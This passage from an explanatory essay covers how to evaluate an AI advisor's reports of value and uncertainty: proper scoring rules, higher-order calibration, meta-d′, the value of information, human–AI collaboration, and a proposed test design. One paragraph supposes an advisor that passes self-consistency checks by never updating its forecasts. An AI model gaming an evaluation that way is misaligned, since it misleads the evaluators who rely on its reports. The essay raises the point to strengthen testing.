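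Their theorems put conditions on the loss, but a short argument gets to the heart of the matter. Let L(Q, y) be the penalty for reporting the belief Q when the result is y. A forecaster whose real belief has a mean of m expects a penalty of

m L(Q, 1) + (1 − m) L(Q, 0).

This formula depends on the real belief only through m. Someone with B's Beta(2, 2) belief and someone who knows that a coin is fair both have m = 0.50, so they expect the same penalty for any given report, and what is best for one to report is best for the other. Therefore, no penalty based on a single result can make honesty the only best policy for both.

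Some loss functions reward overconfidence. One approach in machine learning is to score each success rate in the forecast with an ordinary scoring rule and average the scores, weighting each rate by its stated probability. With the Brier score, an honest Beta(2, 2) forecast for B has an expected penalty of 0.30, while falsely claiming to know that the rate is exactly 0.50 lowers the expected penalty to 0.25. Developers often counter this by adding a penalty for moving away from a flat distribution. The reported uncertainty then depends on the weight of that penalty as well as on the evidence.

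Bengs and colleagues explain that the evaluator judges a forecast about rates by outcomes, because nobody observes the rates that could properly test it. They infer that learning about epistemic uncertainty has to be Bayesian and start from a prior. The advisor in the running example gets its belief about B this way, so the result does not undermine the calculation, although the belief can still be wrong if the prior is wrong. The result is more of a problem for neural networks trained to output their own epistemic uncertainty, and probably for a language model that simply states how unsure it is.

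*Decision-Aligned Evaluation of Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) leaves out second-order forecasts, partly because they have no broadly accepted evaluation protocol and because choices that maximise expected utility use only the averaged prediction. The second reason holds for a single choice, but someone who will choose ten times should start with B and never use the coin.

### Higher-order calibration

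The two-result trick can be generalized. *Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration* (Ahdritz, Gollakota and colleagues, 2024) defines a predictor as higher-order calibrated if, among all cases that receive the same second-order forecast, the true probabilities are distributed as the forecast describes. To test the advice on option B, the evaluator would gather every option for which the advisor has a Beta(2, 2) belief. If the advisor is higher-order calibrated, the true success rates of these options should follow that distribution, with 42.5% of them above 0.55.

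This avoids Bengs and colleagues' obstacle by making the forecast about a group of options instead of a single one. The true rates in a group have a spread that can be compared with the forecast, whereas a single option's true rate is a fixed number.

Ahdritz and colleagues prove that a higher-order calibrated predictor's estimate of aleatoric uncertainty equals the average true randomness of the cases in the group, and that its estimate of epistemic uncertainty equals the spread of their true probabilities. For options like B, these would be variances of 0.20 and 0.05. The guarantee needs no assumptions about the process that produces the data, but it holds only on average over the group. An advisor that assigned the same broad belief to every option could satisfy it, just as an advisor that always gives a probability of 50% can be calibrated.

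In their running example, a model gives a 50% chance that the patient in an X-ray needs a cast. The scan may be truly ambiguous, or the model may be unable to tell a clear "yes" from a clear "no". With one doctor's opinion per scan, half the answers are "yes" in either case. With two independent opinions per scan, the doctors disagree on half of the ambiguous scans and none of the clear ones.

The method therefore needs several independent results for each case. With k results per case, an evaluator can recover the first k moments of the distribution of true probabilities, which are the averages of θ, θ² and so on up to θᵏ. Two results are enough to split the variance. Estimating the distribution's full shape takes more, and the error shrinks in proportion to 1/√k. Ahdritz and colleagues' general bound implies that about 1,000 cases per distinct forecast, with two results each, would give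 95% confidence of being within 0.1 on their measure of distance. That margin is as large as the distance between B and a fair coin. But the bound covers the worst case, and the 100 pairs above would be enough to begin testing whether options like B vary at all.

Scoring forecasts of pairs also restores some of the reward for honesty. If the advisor must give probabilities for two successes, one success and none, its honest forecast for B has an expected Brier-type penalty of 0.660, summed over the three outcomes, compared with 0.675 if it treats B as a fair coin. But an advisor that reported a different curve with the same mean and variance would incur no extra penalty.

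The researchers tested the method on 10,000 small photographs of things like trucks and deer, each labelled by at least 50 people. Estimates of aleatoric uncertainty became more accurate with more labels per image, and using more than two clearly helped. Images with mostly epistemic uncertainty tended to show objects from odd angles or cropped closely, and people found them easy to label. Images with mostly aleatoric uncertainty were mainly of poor quality, and people disagreed about them.

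Many decisions do not provide repeated results. Ahdritz and colleagues give the example of health outcomes, which happen once per patient. The method therefore can't be used for a forecast about one patient, but it can be used for a forecast about a treatment, because different patients can supply the repeated tries. For a merger or a career change, there may be nothing that counts as a second try.

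### How sure the advisor is of its own verdict

A statement such as "I am 57% sure that A is the better option" is about the advisor's own answer. Psychologists call the ability to judge one's own answers metacognition, and they separate two parts of it. One is telling correct answers from wrong ones, and the other is calibration, which means that confidence matches how often the answers are correct. Someone who gives 100% confidence to every correct answer and 99% to every wrong one distinguishes them perfectly but is badly calibrated.

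Servajean and Servajean (2026) argue in *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* that the usual measure of the ability to distinguish right from wrong answers is misleading, because it also rises with performance on the task. They recommend a measure from psychology called meta-d′. The ordinary d′ is the distance, in standard deviations, between the signals a person gets from two categories, so a larger d′ means that the categories are easier to tell apart. Meta-d′ is the d′ that an ideal observer would need to produce the observed confidence ratings. A ratio of meta-d′ to d′ of 1 means that the confidence ratings use all the information behind the answers.

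They tested three 2025 models, GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Mistral-Medium-2508, on three tasks: judging whether a sentence was positive or negative, whether it came from speech or writing, and whether someone had removed a "the" from it. The ratios ran from about 0.65 to about 0.90, so the models' confidence was informative but left some information unused. The usual measure mostly tracked task skill, with a rank correlation of 0.9. In one comparison, it ranked DeepSeek above Mistral, while the ratio ranked Mistral higher.

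This would help an evaluator compare how well advisors pick the better option. It does not separate ignorance from chance, since either can make a model unsure of an answer. Servajean and Servajean also point out that their tasks involve no exploration, and suggest bandit problems as the next test.

### Did the information help as much as predicted?

If an advisor says a free trial of B is worth 0.025, an evaluator can check that prediction by simulation. The evaluator draws many true success rates from the prior, one for each simulated option, then generates two results per option and keeps the options with one success and one failure. The advisor sees one more result for each remaining option and chooses between that option and A. The realised gain is the true success rate of the advisor's choice minus 0.55, the rate it would have had without the trial.

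That gain should average 0.025, although single cases vary by about 0.14. About 130 options would be enough to show that the average is above zero, but measuring it to within a tenth of its size would take more than 3,000. If the evaluator does not know the true rates and must rely on one later result each from B and A, showing that the gain is above zero takes about 1,600 options. It therefore makes sense to start with simulated cases, where the true rates are known.

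*Best-of-Evidence* (2026) applies the same standard to AI systems that gather evidence under a budget. It values the evidence by the expected utility of the candidate the system then selects.

The evaluator should check what an advisor does as well as what it predicts. *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* (2026) tested small open models that search for evidence before answering a question. After judging five results in a row useless, Qwen3-8B stopped to answer on only 1 of 292 questions. In exploratory results for models of about this size, answering at that point succeeded 15–17% of the time, while continuing to search succeeded at most 7% of the time. Wrong estimates do not fully explain the failure to stop. Qwen3-8B did overestimate the value of continuing, but Qwen2.5-7B also rarely stopped, even though it overestimated the value of answering immediately.

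Stated resilience is easier to check because the predicted changes in the estimates can be compared with the actual changes without knowing the true rates. Across many options like B, the upward and downward changes should cancel out. If the estimates rise on average as evidence arrives, the advisor had been setting its estimates for little-known options too low. The average squared change should also equal the average fall in the advisor's stated variance. For one trial of B, both are 0.01.

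An advisor can pass these checks by never updating its forecast. If it claims that nothing could change its 50% estimate for B, and then keeps that estimate whatever the evidence, its prediction about its own updates is perfectly accurate. The evaluator therefore also has to score the forecasts it gives after seeing new evidence against later results, where an advisor that never updates will score worse than one that learns.

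### What an ideal user could do with the advice

Accurate advice can still fail to improve anyone's decisions. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-Making*, measure how much it could improve them by imagining an ideal user who knows how all the available signals relate to the truth and always picks the action with the best expected payoff. Let R(V) be that user's average payoff when they see the signals V, and let D be the decisions that real people made. The value that a new signal V adds to what people already use is

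R(D and V together) − R(D).

The ideal user sees the real people's decisions as one more signal. If people had already used the new information well, their decisions would reflect it, and the difference would be small.

In the running example, this formula shows that knowing B's 0.50 rests on two results gains an ideal user nothing if they will choose once, but up to 0.29 successes if they will choose ten times. An experiment that measured only expected successes and had each person choose once would therefore find no benefit in even the best report of epistemic uncertainty. Guo, Hartline and colleagues (2024) note in *Unexploited Information Value in Human-AI Collaboration*, an early version of the framework, that two signals may be useful together even if neither is useful alone. B's short record and the number of choices ahead are an example.

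To test the framework, Guo and colleagues had 421 people guess the prices of 12 houses each, then revise their guesses after seeing an AI model's prediction. The experiment used two models with similar average errors, 14.3% and 14.5%. One used two house features that the researchers had disguised so that people could not interpret them, which meant its predictions could add more to human judgment. This model reduced people's errors by 6.2 percentage points, compared with 6.0 for the other. The difference is in the predicted direction but very small.

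Explanations made more difference. Errors fell by 6.9 points when people saw highlights on the features where the first model had a lot to add to human guesses, compared with 5.9 points with an ordinary explanation and 6.0 with none. For the model with less to add, the highlighted version reduced errors by only 5.3 points. The researchers built the difference between the models into the experiment, which they call a proof of concept.

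The framework is also useful for finding out where value gets lost. In a reanalysis of an experiment on spotting fake videos, the AI's predictions contained about 65% of all the value available to an ideal user, and people's unaided judgments about 15%. The judgments of people who had seen the AI's predictions contained about 30%. Most of what the AI could have contributed never reached the final decision. (Guo and colleagues scored these judgments with the Brier score because the original study's absolute error is not a proper rule.)

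Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, split this kind of shortfall into two parts. For squared error and similar losses, they prove that the improvement over a person who makes the best use of their own knowledge equals

the value the AI's information adds − the loss from using it imperfectly.

If the second part is larger, the advice does harm. How much an AI adds also depends on what the user already knows, so a benchmark score for the AI alone can mislead. In one of their examples, a disease affects one person in a thousand. A doctor and an AI each detect 70% of cases and wrongly flag 1% of healthy people. A flag from either alone means a 6.5% chance of disease, which may not justify treatment. If their errors are independent, flags from both mean an 83% chance.

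Amin and colleagues focus on people who treat the AI's advice as independent of their own evidence when the two overlap. Suppose the user has already heard about B's one success and one failure from the seller, and the advisor's report is based on the same two results. A user who counts them twice will think B has succeeded twice in four tries. Their estimate stays at 0.50, but they will value another trial at 0.011 instead of 0.025, and with three choices ahead they will start with A instead of B. A test that measured only the user's expected value would not detect the mistake. An advisor can prevent the double counting by naming the source of its results.

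In the model, a weak AI can make people worse off when its information overlaps moderately with theirs. When the overlap is large, people never do best by using its advice. The model also implies that a good enough AI should eventually decide alone, but only if people never get better at using it. These theoretical results depend on simplified, normally distributed signals.

Following advice also takes effort. In *The Value of AI Advice*, Wolczynski, Saar-Tsechansky and Wang (2024) argue for judging an advisor by how much it improves on what the person would achieve alone, minus the burden of dealing with the advice, such as the time an expert spends on a recommendation that contradicts their own judgment. Over ten choices, starting with B adds at most 0.029 expected successes per choice. If the effort of reading the longer message and tracking results outweighs that gain for the user, "take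 A" is the better advice.

### A proposed test

The following proposed test combines these parts to measure whether an advisor keeps value and uncertainty separate. It is not an established benchmark.

The evaluator gives the advisor A's known success rate of 55%, a record for B, and the number of choices ahead. The prompt also states that every success rate for B was equally likely beforehand, that trying B costs nothing extra, and that each result arrives before the next choice. The advisor has to report B's expected value, how far one more result would move it, and which option to try first. All of B's records have equal numbers of successes and failures, which keeps its expected value at 0.50:

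| B's record | Expected value | Standard deviation of the belief about B's rate | Choices ahead needed before B should go first |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tries | 0.50 | 0.29 | 2 |
| 1 success in 2 | 0.50 | 0.22 | 3 |
| 5 successes in 10 | 0.50 | 0.14 | 9 |
| 50 successes in 100 | 0.50 | 0.05 | More than 10 |

One part of the test keeps the number of choices fixed and shortens the record. The stated value should stay the same. If it falls, the advisor is penalizing B for being unfamiliar, and if it rises, the estimate includes an exploration bonus. The stated uncertainty should rise as the record gets shorter. *Uncertainty Quantification for Machine Learning* (2025) shows that a standard family of measures of epistemic uncertainty never decreases when a belief spreads out around the same mean.

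The other part fixes the record and changes the number of choices. The recommended first option should switch from A to B at the point in the last column. The evaluator needs to test numbers of choices on both sides of that point, because an advisor could get many answers right by following a crude rule such as "explore if there is more than one choice". A related test found that language models were similarly crude, following the sign of the evidence but ignoring its size. In *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026), researchers asked models whether to act, using questions with a calculated score for the evidence. Most of the 21 models in the main comparison said "yes" much more often once the score rose from −1 to 0, but none said it reliably more often at +3 than at +1. The models ran with reasoning switched off, so newer reasoning models may do better.

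The evaluator should score each recommendation by how many expected successes it gives up. Marking every answer right or wrong would be unfair, because some answers near the switching point hardly matter. With 5 successes in 10 and nine choices ahead, for example, starting with B gains only 0.003 successes. With B's usual record, recommending B to someone choosing once would give up 0.05 expected successes, but recommending A first to someone with three choices ahead would give up only 0.01.

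A further set of prompts should leave out the number of choices. *Training Language Models To Be Coherent Decision-Makers* (2026) offers a good way to do this. Its prompts ask for a probability and a decision separately, and when they withhold a cost, they replace the sentence that gives it with an irrelevant one of the same length. The two versions then differ only in whether the model can work out the cost. When the number of choices is missing, the advisor should ask for it, or give one answer for a single choice and another for several.

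The evaluator should also shuffle the order and names of the options, switch between success and failure rates, and repeat each prompt, since earlier experiments found that wording and order can change models' answers.

Passing these tests would show that the advisor calculates well, but it would take a separate experiment to show that its advice helps people. Participants could read one of the three versions of the advice compared earlier, then play a game of ten choices between A and an option like B, with a payment for each success. Reporting uncertainty could add at most 0.29 successes per game on average, which is the gap between always taking A and following the best plan. The number of successes in a game varies much more than that by luck, so the researchers would need several hundred games per group to detect even the full difference. They could reduce the noise by scoring each choice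 by the chosen option's true success rate instead of by its result.

### When nobody knows the true value

The proposed test gives the advisor a prior, which real users usually can't do. An advisor could therefore answer every prompt correctly and still overestimate untested options in practice. The test would miss this error because it checks only whether the advisor reasons correctly from the prior it is given. If the pessimistic prior were the correct one for B, a user with ten choices who followed the advice to start with B would lose, on average, 0.30 successes on the first try alone.

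An evaluator can get closer to real conditions by using options with long records, such as a supplier with 1,000 past deliveries. The evaluator shows the advisor two results chosen at random, asks for its advice, and treats the hidden results as the truth. This tests the advisor's own prior as well as its arithmetic. However, people tend to drop options that start badly, so options with long records are probably better than average, and an advisor tuned on them would overestimate new options. The evaluator could reduce this bias by following options from their first try, including those later abandoned, but that takes much longer.

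Even this fails for one-off decisions, such as whether two particular companies should merge. An evaluator can record whether the merger succeeded, but not what would have happened without it, and there is no group of similar cases whose spread of true rates could be compared with the forecast. The evaluator can still vary the description of the evidence and check that the stated value changes only when it should. They can also use proper scoring rules to score the advisor's forecasts of smaller events whose results will be known, such as whether a regulator will approve the deal. Good scores on those events give some reason to trust the larger judgment, though how much depends on how similar the evaluator judges the two kinds of forecast to be.
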